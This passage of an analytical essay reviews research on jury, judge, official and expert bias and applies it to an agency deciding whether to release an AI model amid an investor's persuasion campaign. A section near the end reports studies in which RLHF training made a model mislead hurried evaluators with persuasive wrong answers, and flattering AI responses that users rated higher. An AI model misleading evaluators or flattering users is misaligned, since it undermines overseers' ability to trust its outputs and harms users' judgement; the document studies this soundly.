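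Sklansky's argument is weaker by his own standard, which is that instructions work well enough if the errors they leave behind don't add appreciably to the ordinary imperfections of a trial. The plain instruction in the wiretap experiment helped, but the conviction rate was still about 26 points higher than among people who had never heard the recording. That gap is larger than the average effect of pretrial publicity before any remedy.

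### Telling a board to ignore a campaign

The chair of a board or agency panel should therefore expect an instruction to reduce the effect of a campaign, not to remove it. Return to the invented example in which a forged letter raises the chance that each of five members votes for release from 40% to 60%. If they vote independently, the letter raises the chance of a majority from 32% to 68%. An instruction that removed a third of the letter's effect would bring that down to about 56%, and one that removed half would bring it to 50%. These reductions come from online participants judging a theft, so they are only a rough guide to what directors or commissioners would do. (Judges, who practise setting evidence aside, are a separate case.)

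The reason the chair gives probably matters more than how firmly she gives it. If she says, "The scientist named on this letter did not write it, and the test it describes never took place," members learn that the letter is worthless as evidence. If she says only that the letter arrived after the deadline, they have no reason to think it is wrong, and a member who believes it reveals a real danger may feel irresponsible ignoring it. When the contents may be true, she could reasonably ask to put the letter in the record and let the other side answer it.

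A campaign is also harder to identify than one excluded wiretap. By the day of the vote, members may have read dozens of the investor's claims in letters, news articles and staff summaries. An order to ignore the letter won't make a member disregard a claim they remember as part of the technical file. The chair would do better to list the false claims and say what the file shows. No jury experiment described here tested such a list, but the recommendation follows from the memory errors that mock jurors make.

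The instruction can also overcorrect. The chair has no unexposed panel to compare hers with, so she can't tell whether the campaign has swayed anyone. If it hasn't, a strong speech about manipulation could bias members against the investor and lead them to discount even its honest evidence. A competitor could exploit this by sending a clumsy forgery in the investor's name and waiting for the chair to denounce it.

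An instruction to disregard information may change a vote without changing the opinion behind it. Sklansky cites a 1994 experiment by Kerwin and Shaffer in which an instruction changed deliberating jurors' verdicts but not their beliefs about the defendant. A changed verdict is enough for a jury, which disbands after one case, but a commissioner who disregards a campaign in today's vote may still be influenced by its portrayal of the company when voting next year.

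The U.S. Supreme Court has held that judges cannot rely on an instruction to make jurors ignore an involuntary confession (*Jackson v. Denno*, 1964) or set aside one defendant's confession when judging another (*Bruton v. United States*, 1968). A court can start again with jurors who have never heard the confession. An agency seldom has a second panel, but if the forged letter went privately to one member, she could step aside and leave the vote to the others, who have not read it. If that leaves four members, the vote can tie.

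## Do moving the case, delay, juror screening, deliberation and sequestration work?

Psychologists usually rate a change of venue as the best remedy for pretrial publicity, because jurors who have never heard of a confession don't have to disregard it. Delay, juror screening and deliberation come after the exposure and are meant to limit the damage. Kerr's 1994 list of common remedies that had relevant research did not include changes of venue or sequestration.

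### Moving the case

*Extra! Extra! Read all about it*, from Palo Alto University, summarises Shirin Bakhshay and Craig Haney's study of 20 California death penalty cases from 1979 to 2005 in which the defence had asked to move the trial. The 1,831 newspaper articles about the cases were overwhelmingly negative, relied heavily on police and prosecutors, and included material that a court would exclude. Judges granted the move in only 6 of 19 cases (32%), and in none of those with the most negative coverage. That percentage is only a rough guide to how often judges agree, because the sample is small and the researchers chose it partly because the complete press files were available.

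Bakhshay and Haney say moving the trial is the only remedy that consistently works. This makes sense, because people can't be biased by a story they never heard, but most of the evidence is indirect. In the shadow-jury study by Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, 85% of the New Yorkers already knew of the police shooting, compared with 5% of the Bostonians. If publicity adds 16 percentage points to the conviction rate among people who know of a case, moving that trial to Boston would cut the average effect from about 14 points to less than 1.

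That calculation assumes that people in the two cities would otherwise judge the officers alike. This can't be tested with the study's data, because no group of Bostonians judged the case without any publicity. The study shows that moving a trial reduces exposure to publicity, but it doesn't show how a move affects verdicts.

Moving a trial is also expensive, since witnesses, lawyers and families have to travel, and it denies the community where the crime happened a say in the verdict. A court can instead bring in jurors from another county, but this is less common. Moving the trial achieves little when the whole country has followed the story, so Kistler (2024) argues that defendants in such cases need a stronger right to question jurors.

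An agency's equivalent of moving a case is to give the decision to a panel that the campaign hasn't reached. This could work better for an agency than for a court if the campaign consists of private letters to five people, because no other qualified person would have read them. It would do much less against a year of newspaper articles or a flooded docket, which a new panel would also have seen.

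The investor in the earlier example can start again as soon as the new names are public, and an AI system could write five more letters the same afternoon, so the agency would have to name the new panel late. It often can't replace commissioners, who hold their seats by law, but it can replace outside evaluators. It should also expect abuse of the procedure, since a sponsor who is about to lose could contaminate the panel on purpose to get a different one. Drawing the new panel at random from a pool of evaluators would make the result harder to predict.

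### Waiting for the effect to fade

In the best-known experiment on delay, Geoffrey Kramer, Norbert Kerr and John Carroll (1990) showed mock jurors either factual publicity, which contained incriminating information about the defendant, or emotional publicity, which incriminated nobody but was likely to arouse anger. Some jurors waited several days before watching the trial. The delay reduced the effect of the factual publicity but not of the emotional publicity.

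Other research found no benefit from delay. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod cite a 1986 study by Davis in which publicity had as much influence after a week as it did immediately. Steblay and colleagues' 1999 analysis of 44 tests found larger effects in studies with longer delays. But those studies may also have used more realistic or more damaging material, so the analysis doesn't show that waiting increases publicity's influence.

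Daftary-Kapur and Penrod also doubt that delaying a trial works, because the New Yorkers they studied were still biased 14 months after the shooting. But none of them had judged the case earlier, so their bias could have been larger at first and partly faded.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had discussed British policies with an AI model or a human persuader 5 to 10 months before, a much longer interval than in earlier follow-ups on AI persuasion. About two thirds of them, 2,782 people, rated the policies again. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of the human conversations from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months and found that neither the AI nor the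 canvassers had a remaining effect on donations.

The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and people who come back may differ from those who don't, although return rates were similar for the AI and human conversations. Still, a drop of about 85% is large. It also fits the 1990 result, because the AI models had persuaded people mainly with facts. By the autumn, a commissioner might forget the investor's statistics but still remember the story of a sick child whom the model could have helped.

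Few agencies can wait ten months, but a shorter delay may be enough. In the *Levers* experiments, only about 40% of the effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and issues, so their results can't be combined into a single decay curve, but together they suggest that much of the effect fades early.

This assumes that the persuader stops. Suppose that each letter from the investor moves a member by 7 points, that 40% of this survives a month, and that the effects of several letters add up. If he writes every month, she will soon be about 12 points from where she started just after each letter and about 5 points just before the next. Postponing the vote would then help the investor, because it gives him time to send more letters. Later letters may well have less effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future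 research. But postponement is a weak safeguard unless the agency also blocks further letters.

Some sponsors want the delay itself. A competitor trying to keep the AI model off the market gains three months of sales each time the panel postpones the vote. The business group behind the Bay Area emails claimed victory when staff recommended a delay.

### Asking people whether they are biased

Judges often ask potential jurors whether they can put aside what they have heard and be fair, but even an honest juror may get the answer wrong. In 1991, Gary Moran and Brian Cutler published surveys of potential jurors in real cases that had attracted heavy coverage. People who knew more about the coverage were more likely to think the defendants guilty, but they were no less likely to say that they could be impartial. A judge who dismissed only those who admitted to bias would have kept many people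 whom the coverage had influenced.

Temple Law's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019) similarly concludes from Ruva and Coy's experiment with the babysitter trial that such questions have limited effect. That experiment supports the conclusion less strongly than the surveys do, because it varied the publicity and the make-up of the juries but not the questions.

Questioning jurors for longer does not clearly work better. In a 1992 experiment by Hedy Dexter, Cutler and Moran, some mock jurors went through extended questioning designed to counter publicity. They saw the defendant as less culpable than other jurors did, but publicity affected them just as much. A warning that makes people sceptical of everything similarly shifts their average judgment without reducing the bias.

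Kistler prefers to ask each potential juror separately what publicity they have seen. Under his proposal, a defendant would have a right to such questions when coverage is so widespread that moving the case would do little good, it contains emotional facts that prejudice potential jurors, and those facts would be blatantly prejudicial as evidence at trial. Separate questioning also keeps potential jurors from learning about the publicity from one another's answers. But in 2022 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Boston Marathon bomber, holding that the trial judge could refuse to ask every potential juror what they had seen or read about the case.

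Asking prospective jurors about exposure has an advantage over asking about fairness, because people can usually report what they have read more accurately than how it changed them. The judge can then decide whether the exposure matters. It is unclear how many biased jurors this would catch, and courts have tended to study other things, such as how long jury selection takes. *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* (2001) describes a four-month trial in which 55 judges tested ways of supervising jury selection in civil cases. Selection was shorter when a judge took part. The average length of selection also fell by nearly half in the four years after the courts changed their rules in 1996. Neither result shows whether fewer biased jurors were seated.

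An agency could apply Kistler's idea to its own panel. If it asked a commissioner whether the investor has influenced her, she would sincerely say no. If it instead asked who has written to her about the model, when, and what they sent, she could check her answers against her inbox. Her answers would still leave out the cloned voice she mistook for a former colleague's and the investor's claims that reached her through a staff summary.

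If receiving a letter were enough to disqualify a member, the investor could remove his firmest opponent by writing to her. It would be safer for the agency to disclose the ordinary contacts on the list, let the other parties answer them, and disqualify a member only for something more serious, such as a secret offer that she did not report.

### Does talking it over help?

Kramer and colleagues found in a 1990 experiment that deliberation strengthened the bias from publicity, apparently because the publicity made jurors who favoured conviction more persuasive, or harder to persuade, than those who favoured acquittal. Lawyers have long hoped for the opposite, that jurors who know nothing about the publicity will correct those who do.

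Christine Ruva and Christina Guenther later tested what happens when only some jurors have seen news about the case. Their 2017 experiment recruited 648 students and formed 126 juries of four to six people, according to a summary by Palo Alto University. Each student read news that made a woman accused of murdering her husband look bad, news that made the husband look bad, or unrelated news. About a week later they watched her trial and deliberated.

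In mixed juries, about half the jurors had read the news against the woman and the rest had read unrelated news. These juries judged her much as juries did when everyone had read the news against her. After deliberating, the jurors in mixed juries who had read unrelated news thought she was more guilty than did jurors who had deliberated only with others who had read unrelated news.

Ruva, Diaz Ortega and O'Grady (2022), in *What Drives a Jury's Deliberation?*, analysed 63 deliberations to see how this happens. Jurors who had read the news against the defendant discussed the trial evidence in a way that favoured the prosecution, and this statistically accounted for the spread of bias to the others. Such a slant is hard to police because a juror can object that a newspaper story isn't evidence, but that objection doesn't apply to a one-sided reading of real testimony.

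Factual errors can also spread during deliberation. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory and decision-making*, Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues (2024) had 275 people read a transcript of a sexual assault case and then discuss it online with two other jurors, whose contributions were scripted. The scripted jurors gave false details on four of the eight questions discussed, and participants later remembered some of these details as trial evidence. In a second study, with 339 people, false details that helped the defence also shifted judgements in its favour. A judge's instruction about misinformation in deliberation made no difference to memory or judgement.

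Participants in the first of those studies had to answer each question before the scripted jurors did and could not argue back, and in the second they only read a deliberation. No one in either study had a chance to correct mistakes, which is the main thing deliberation is supposed to allow. Real discussion doesn't seem to correct many mistakes either. In the juries that Ruva and Guenther studied, deliberation did not change how often people mistook news for testimony.

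### Why the studies disagree

Deliberation has also reduced bias. In a 2000 study by Kamala London and Narina Nunez, mock jurors who had heard inadmissible evidence were more inclined to convict before they deliberated, but much less so afterwards. Curley and colleagues cite research by Lecci and Myers on attitudes that people bring to court, such as a general readiness to convict. Answers to a questionnaire about these attitudes explained 21% of the variation in verdicts before deliberation and 15% afterwards.

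One likely reason for the difference is that jurors share some biases but not others. Jurors' attitudes vary, so a harsh juror and a lenient one can partly cancel each other out. Hostile publicity pushes everyone who sees it in the same direction, so its effects don't cancel out. Curley and colleagues make this point about averaging in general, and recommend choosing juries whose members differ.

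The 2017 experiment offers some support for that advice. Among people who had read the news against the husband, 84% favoured acquittal after deliberating with others who had read the same news, compared with 64% of those who deliberated on mixed juries. But deliberating on mixed juries did not change how these people interpreted the evidence, so jurors with opposite biases may reach a more balanced vote while still misreading it.

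The closeness of the case also matters. Suppose a campaign adds 10 percentage points to the chance that each of five panel members votes for release, and that the members vote independently and decide by majority.

| How close the case is | One member, without and with the campaign | Majority of five, without and with the campaign | Effect on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 45% and 55% | 41% and 59% | 19 pp |
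| Clearly against release | 10% and 20% | 1% and 6% | 5 pp |

Even without discussion, a majority vote nearly doubles the campaign's effect in the close case and halves it in the clear one. Discussion can have a similar effect if members tend to join the majority, and jurors seem to do so. *A Jury of One*, which analyses questionnaires from real jurors, reports a strong relation between the first ballot and the final verdict. Kerr and two colleagues tested for this effect with mock juries in 1999 and found that deliberation increased the bias from publicity when the case was close and reduced it when the case was clear.

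It may also matter whether jurors know what they are supposed to ignore. Jurors can remind each other that the judge excluded a piece of testimony, but they can't point out that someone's vague bad impression of the defendant came from the news.

In Ruva and Guenther's experiment, the news against the defendant spread to other jurors, but in Ruva and Coy's babysitter trial, the doubts about the prosecution spread. According to Palo Alto University's summary, Ruva and Coy conclude that the effect of deliberation may depend on the slant of the publicity, the make-up of the jury and the type of case.

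Because bias can spread during deliberation, the investor might need to persuade only one member instead of three. That member would then argue his reading of the technical file in deliberations he can't attend. Jury experiments are only a partial guide, because about half of each mixed jury had seen the publicity, compared with one in five members of this panel. A lone advocate could just as easily fail. But the panel's chair should not assume that four members who never saw the letter will offset the influence of the one who did, particularly when the vote is close.

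### Isolating the decision-makers

Sequestration seems to be the strictest of the courts' remedies, but its effect on verdicts appears not to have been measured. New York had a good opportunity to measure it in 1995. Until then, it was the only American state that sequestered deliberating juries in every criminal case, putting jurors up in hotels overnight. The legislature then let judges decide in all but the most serious cases. According to *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State*, by April 1999 the change had spared more than 14,000 people from sequestration and saved nearly $3.5 million, about $250 a person.

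The courts used those figures to argue for making the change permanent. The courts could also have compared verdicts before and after 1995, or asked jurors in both periods what news they had seen. Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether, or how much, the old rule protected defendants.

Sequestration can also distort a verdict. Jurors who resent being isolated may blame one side, or give in to the majority so they can go home. Sequestered jurors also spend their days with court officers, whom they may associate with the prosecution. Welty, in *Jury Sequestration*, cites advice to sequester jurors only in the most serious cases and for the shortest possible time.

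New York's sequestration rule covered only deliberation. Before then, jurors usually went home every night of the trial, where they could watch television and, in later years, use a phone. Cheryl Thomas surveyed jurors in England and Wales for the Ministry of Justice's *Are Juries Fair?* (2010). In high-profile cases, 12% admitted looking up their case on the internet during the trial, and 26% said they had seen something about it there. Both figures are probably too low, since looking was against the rules.

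Lawyers and judges can report only the juror misconduct that comes to light. In *Jurors and New Media Research Highlights*, 200 of 867 American judges and attorneys (23%) said they had been involved in a case where a juror misused new media, and 91 had encountered several. Each respondent may have taken part in hundreds of trials, so the 23% doesn't measure how often such misconduct occurs per trial.

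Courts commonly tell jurors not to search online, and some also give them a written notice. Jurors can reread the notice, and it can explain why a quick search is unfair to the parties. There seems to be no experiment comparing what juries look up with and without a notice.

An agency's closest equivalent to sequestration is a quiet period, when members accept no outside contact for the last days or weeks before a vote. It would block a letter sent the evening before the vote, but it would not undo the effect of what members had already read. It would also be easy to breach by accident. For example, a commissioner who asks an AI assistant a factual question about the model may get an answer drawn from commentary that the investor placed online months earlier. To be effective, the quiet period would have to cover searches and research tools as well as visitors.

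### Hiding who decides

If the investor doesn't know who is on the panel, he can't write to its members by name. Courts have tried withholding jurors' names since 1977, when a federal judge in New York seated what is usually called the first fully anonymous American jury, in a trial of the drug dealer Nicky Barnes and others. Mangat (2018), in *A Jury of Your [Redacted]*, recounts that a defendant then found out an acquaintance of his was on the jury, and that he and the others paid $75,000 for a vote to acquit, a bribe the secrecy made harder to detect.

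Anonymity may also change the verdict. In a 1998 mock-jury experiment by Lynn Hazelwood and John Brigham, which Mangat describes, anonymous jurors returned about 15% more guilty verdicts than jurors whose identities were known. The researchers told some anonymous jurors that the secrecy was to prevent harassment and others that it was for their safety, but neither explanation significantly changed the verdicts.

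Mangat thinks that anonymous jurors feel less accountable and so may think less carefully. *Nameless Justice* (1996) takes a more favourable view, arguing for routine anonymity in criminal trials because it relieves jurors' fear, which would make their answers during screening more reliable and their verdicts fairer. If jurors whose names are public sometimes acquit because they are afraid, some of the additional convictions could be correct. The experiment can't show whether they were. It also didn't test whether anonymity keeps persuaders away, which is what an agency would most want to know.

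Ressler (2024) wants courts to consider anonymity for a different reason, which is that jurors in civil as well as criminal cases can lose their privacy through social media. But Mangat notes that lawyers can also find biased jurors by using software to search their online histories, and that anonymity makes this software useless. Similarly, an agency that hides its evaluators from the investor also hides them from rivals who might have spotted a conflict of interest, so someone inside the agency would have to check for conflicts.

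The federal appeals court in Chicago calls a jury anonymous if the parties don't know who the jurors are, and confidential if only the public doesn't. An agency could keep evaluators' names from both the company and the public until the decision, then publish them with the reasons for it. Mangat similarly proposes requiring anonymous juries to explain their verdicts. Publishing the names and reasons would restore some accountability, but too late to replace an evaluator with an undisclosed interest.

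Keeping names secret can protect outside evaluators, at least when many people could do the job, but not commissioners, whose appointments are public. If only a few dozen people have the expertise to judge a new AI model, the investor can use an AI system to write to all of them without finding out which ones the agency chose.

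## Are judges, officials and expert evaluators harder to sway?

An agency that can't keep the investor from reaching its commissioners has to hope that they resist persuasion better than the people in the jury experiments. American appeal courts make a similar assumption about judges who try cases without a jury. These judges often have to hear evidence before they can exclude it, and the appeal courts presume that they can then disregard it when they reach a verdict.

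### Seven tests on sitting judges

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested that presumption on 265 sitting judges at five judicial conferences. The judges decided short written cases on anonymous questionnaires. Some read a version that included information they were not allowed to use, and others read the same case without it. In five of the cases, the judges also had to rule on whether the information could be used, and the table counts only those who ruled it inadmissible.

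| Information the judges should have ignored | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured man's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average award | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Injured man's offer to settle for $175,000 | Average award | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's private admission to his lawyer | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
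| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Injured man's old fraud convictions | Average award | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a search | Upheld the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession obtained after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

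The two settlement figures come from one case, about a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm in a road accident. The researchers expected anchoring, in which people estimating an uncertain number start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little. They reminded the judges in the questionnaire that settlement talks were not evidence, but the demand still influenced the awards. A few huge awards inflate the averages, so the medians are a better guide. The median rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high demand and fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low one. An investor could try the same thing by putting a convenient figure for acceptable risk in a letter that a regulator isn't supposed to consider.

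In the contract case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. On a confidential tape, he told a lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for it. Some judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case after hearing such a tape. The effect of the old fraud convictions was the least certain in the table, because the difference in awards fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The sentencing result came from only 25 judges, but it was clear. All 12 who had not seen the forbidden facts gave the minimum sentence, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen them and refused to use them.

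Prior differences between the judges who excluded the evidence and those who admitted it are unlikely to explain the sexual assault result, even though that result counts only the judges who excluded it. If the victim's history had made no difference, about 24 of the 48 judges who read it should have convicted. Only 7 of the 35 who excluded it did so, so even if all 13 who admitted it had convicted, the total would have been 20. A similar calculation narrowly rules out this explanation in the contract case, though chance could account for part of the gap in either case.

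The groups of judges averaged 7 to 14 years on the bench. In the six cases where Wistrich and colleagues checked, they found no sign that more experienced judges were better at ignoring the information.

### Why the confession had so little effect

The judges did much better with the confession and the search. The confession included details that only the robber would have known, so it was probably true, and 53 of the 54 judges who read it excluded it. Their conviction rate was only 3 percentage points higher than that of judges who never saw it. In the experiment by Engel and colleagues, members of the public who were simply told to disregard a wiretapped admission still had a conviction rate 26 points too high. The cases differ, and the judges' 3-point figure has a margin of error of about 15 points, but the contrast suggests that judges can sometimes set aside true and damaging evidence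 when other people can't.

Wistrich and colleagues doubted that respect for constitutional rights explained the difference, since they saw no reason for judges to take a confidential talk with a lawyer less seriously than an unlawful interrogation. They noticed that convictions and rulings on searches are likely to be appealed, while higher courts seldom overturn an award for pain and suffering or an acquittal. Judges may be more careful when they expect a higher court to check their work. If this is right, a regulator whose written reasons face review in court would be better protected than a company board whose vote nobody reviews. However, the researchers drew this idea from the results of seven cases and said testing it would take more data.

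They also suggested that the judges may use rules of thumb for familiar problems. In the search case, a police officer said that he had smelled drugs in a parked car. A judge who routinely rejects such claims would reject this one whether or not she knew that the car contained drugs and a murder weapon. In the confession case, a judge may have known that the confession was affecting her and demanded stronger proof from the remaining evidence to compensate. A commissioner deciding whether to release a new kind of AI model has no such rule of thumb.

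The judges may also have been able to ignore the information in the other cases but unwilling to, as the just verdict hypothesis would predict. Wistrich and colleagues think this unlikely, because it is hard to see why a sense of justice would lead a judge to award more to a plaintiff who had demanded more. That argument holds for the settlement demands but is weaker for the tape, which showed that the consultant was suing over a promise nobody had made.

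### Officials and the public in the same experiments

Most decisions about AI will fall to officials who lack a judge's training in setting evidence aside. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer reviewed experiments run on both the public and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%), after a correction for the number of tests.

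This could mean that officials are about as easy to influence as anyone else. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that many of the experiments hardly influenced anyone. An experiment that influences neither group can't show which is harder to persuade. After removing unsuitable tests and combining similar ones, they found that only 28 of the treatments had a statistically significant effect on the public and 30 had one on elites.

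Among the 30 treatments that clearly affected elites, 19 (63%) had a significantly larger or smaller effect on the public. That percentage is probably too high, because chance makes some effects look large in small samples of officials, and selecting only significant results favors those effects. Guntermann and Lenz reported the size of each difference but not its direction, so their figures don't show that officials are more resistant.

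Holding office doesn't seem to make people less partisan. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Bram found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. This doesn't show how easily a message would change their minds, but it does identify a motive that a persuasion campaign could appeal to.

Officials can also be wrong about what the public wants. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 Americans over 20 years. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, and those who had worked in government were no more accurate. A regulator who misjudges public opinion in the same way is unlikely to notice when thousands of forged comments misrepresent it.

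### Randomly assigned lobbying

Legislators are unusual among decision-makers because researchers can try to influence them as they do their ordinary work and then check the public record for effects. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, worked with three real lobbyists in two American state legislatures and found no significant effect in any of four experiments.

In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators in person on randomly chosen bills. A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators. Legislators cosponsored the bills, a public sign of support, 16.3% of the time without a briefing, 13.5% when assigned to the campaigner and 26.7% when assigned to the staff member.

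Camp and colleagues concluded that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than lobbyists. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because two popular bills had by chance gone disproportionately to the staff member. After the researchers adjusted for this, his effect was 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. The conclusion is more plausible because an experiment with the same staff member a year earlier had found an increase of about 5 points.

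The other three experiments used emails about funding for higher education and counted supportive tweets. In two of them, every legislator received a request to tweet and only some also received a one-page research report, so these experiments tested the effect of the report, not the request. Legislators who received the report tweeted slightly less often than the others (1.4% versus 2.9% in the first year and 2.4% versus 3.4% in the second). In the last experiment, nobody tweeted. All four experiments took place after the bills or budget items had been drafted, so they don't show whether lobbyists have more influence earlier or in private.

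Where lobbying happens may matter too. In *Social Lobbying*, a 2022 study by Christian Grose and colleagues, a lobbying firm randomly chose which legislators' offices to lobby socially, outside the workplace. Those legislators more often publicly supported the policy the firm wanted. Camp and colleagues put the increase at 12 percentage points and note that the same lobbying had no such effect inside the capitol building. A dinner gives the lobbyist more time and attention, and perhaps some goodwill, and the study doesn't show which of these made the difference.

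Fewer experiments have measured votes. Camp and colleagues describe one by Alan Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's employee made legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents increased support. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had earlier found in Michigan that constituents' calls raised support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 percentage points. Legislators seem to discount messages they know come from an interest group and to take voters more seriously. A sponsor therefore has good reason to make its message appear to come from constituents, as the campaigns in California and North Carolina did.

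However, officials tend to dismiss letters from people who disagree with them, according to a study in which Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes showed state and local policymakers a hypothetical letter that either supported or opposed a controversial policy (MSUToday, 2023). This offers only weak protection against a campaign, because it depends on the letter's conclusion rather than its quality. It would not stop the investor from strengthening the views of a commissioner who already favours release.

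In another experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman studied an organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The organisation randomly decided which offices to tell about the donations. Senior policymakers made themselves available considerably more often when they knew they would be meeting donors. Like Kreps and Kriner's experiment with AI-written letters, the study measured access, not persuasion.

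None of these experiments involved regulators. Regulators may be harder to influence than legislators because they don't need campaign donations or votes and often have to justify their decisions in writing, but nobody seems to have randomly assigned real lobbying to them.

### Experts who know too much about the case

The five-member panel could rely on an outside engineer who has no stake in the vote. Forensic science is the best test of how well such experts resist irrelevant information, because researchers can show an examiner the same evidence twice and change only what they say about the case.

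In 2006, Itiel Dror and two colleagues tested whether background information would sway five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each examiner unknowingly re-examined a pair of prints that he or she had judged to be a match about five years earlier. The researchers said that the prints came from the case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the Madrid train bombings, and asked the examiners to ignore that background. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide and one still saw a match.

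Five people is a very small sample, and examiners sometimes change their minds without hearing a misleading story. But in a larger test published in 2012, fingerprint examiners repeated about nine out of ten of their earlier decisions, and at that rate four changes out of five would be extremely unlikely.

Knowing who is paying can also affect an expert's judgement. Daniel Murrie and colleagues hired 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. On one measure the gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. All of them used established scoring systems, but these evidently left enough room for judgement for the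 scores to differ by side. An engineer paid by a company to test its AI model is in a similar position, and may sincerely believe the fee makes no difference.

An expert's bias can also mislead the people who rely on her. Curley and colleagues describe the criminalist paradox. Suppose a forensic scientist knows that the suspect has confessed, and this makes her more confident that an unclear DNA sample is his. The jury then hears about the confession and the DNA, and treats them as two independent reasons to convict, although the confession influenced the DNA finding. If the panel's engineer reads the investor's letter before writing her report, commissioners could count the letter's claims twice in the same way.

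### Recording a judgement before seeing the rest

Curley and colleagues recommend that expert witnesses use a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner receives information. For a fingerprint, it works roughly like this:

1. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene by itself and records its features, and how confident she is about them.
2. She then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
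3. She may revise her first description within set limits, but has to log each change and the reason for it.
4. She receives other information only if she needs it for the comparison, in a fixed order, and again logs any change. A confession tells her nothing about the prints, so she never sees it.

The order in which a fingerprint examiner sees the prints matters because a crime-scene mark is often blurred. An examiner who sees the suspect's clear print first may find the same features in the blur. If she writes down what she sees in the mark before looking at the suspect's print, a reviewer can check whether the comparison changed her reading.

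No trial seems to have compared the error rates of working examiners with and without the full procedure. The case for it rests on the experiments showing that context changes experts' conclusions, and on the reasonable assumption that information an examiner hasn't seen can't bias her. The log doesn't remove bias, and an examiner who has committed herself in writing might become too reluctant to correct a mistake.

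The procedure would be harder to apply to an AI model than to a fingerprint. An evaluator could score the raw test results before reading the company's interpretation, but she might need the company to explain how it ran the tests. Someone else would have to decide which parts of the file she needs and which are advocacy. The procedure also wouldn't hide who was paying her, unless the agency appointed her and didn't tell her who was paying.

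### When the evaluator is judging an AI's answers

People who test AI models face a further problem, because training may have taught the model to produce answers that evaluators like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, a developer rewards a model for answers that people approve of. To test the consequences, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked paid evaluators to judge, within 3 to 10 minutes, whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

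The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. The trained model gave more persuasive arguments for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple checks a hurried evaluator would try. The models are now very old, and the evaluators might have done better with a full day for each answer. But the experiment showed that training can make a model better at misleading evaluators without anyone telling it to deceive.

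Later research found that people can give high ratings to flattery as well as to false arguments. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 1,604 people dealing with personal conflicts received AI responses that either flattered them or didn't. Those who were flattered became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the responses as higher in quality. The participants were not professional evaluators, so the results are more a reason for caution about relying on the public's ratings than a measure of trained testers' performance.

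Expert testers can notice problems that users miss. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The testers' doubts didn't stop the release because the company had no rule requiring it to act on them and no specific test for flattery that could have supported them.

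### Expertise, experience or procedure?

Experience alone seems to offer little protection. More experienced judges were no better at ignoring inadmissible information, and people who had worked in government were no better at judging public opinion. Expertise can help when it comes with a settled way of handling a familiar problem, which may be why the judges were able to disregard an unlawful confession. But expertise didn't prevent fingerprint examiners from changing their conclusions or psychologists from favouring the side they thought had hired them. In the AI persuasion experiments, knowing more about an issue also protected members of the public only weakly.

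Procedure is more promising, mainly because it can keep information away from the person who decides. Wistrich and colleagues propose assigning two judges to each case, one to handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence and the other to decide the outcome. The judges could swap roles in the next case. The researchers also prefer firm rules of exclusion to flexible standards, which encourage lawyers to show a judge forbidden material in the hope that she will admit it. They tested neither idea, but their experiments give an estimate of what perfect separation could achieve. Judges who never saw the sexual history convicted 49% of the time, compared with 20% for those who saw it and ruled it inadmissible.

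A second judge has to spend time learning the case, and a staff lawyer who screened mail for an agency's commissioners would need similar time. The lawyer would also need clear grounds for withholding a letter, because an investor's evidence may be true even if it is unwelcome. She would still read every letter herself, so a persuasive one could lead her to forward a claim she should have withheld.

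## Do warnings, labels and training reduce AI persuasion?

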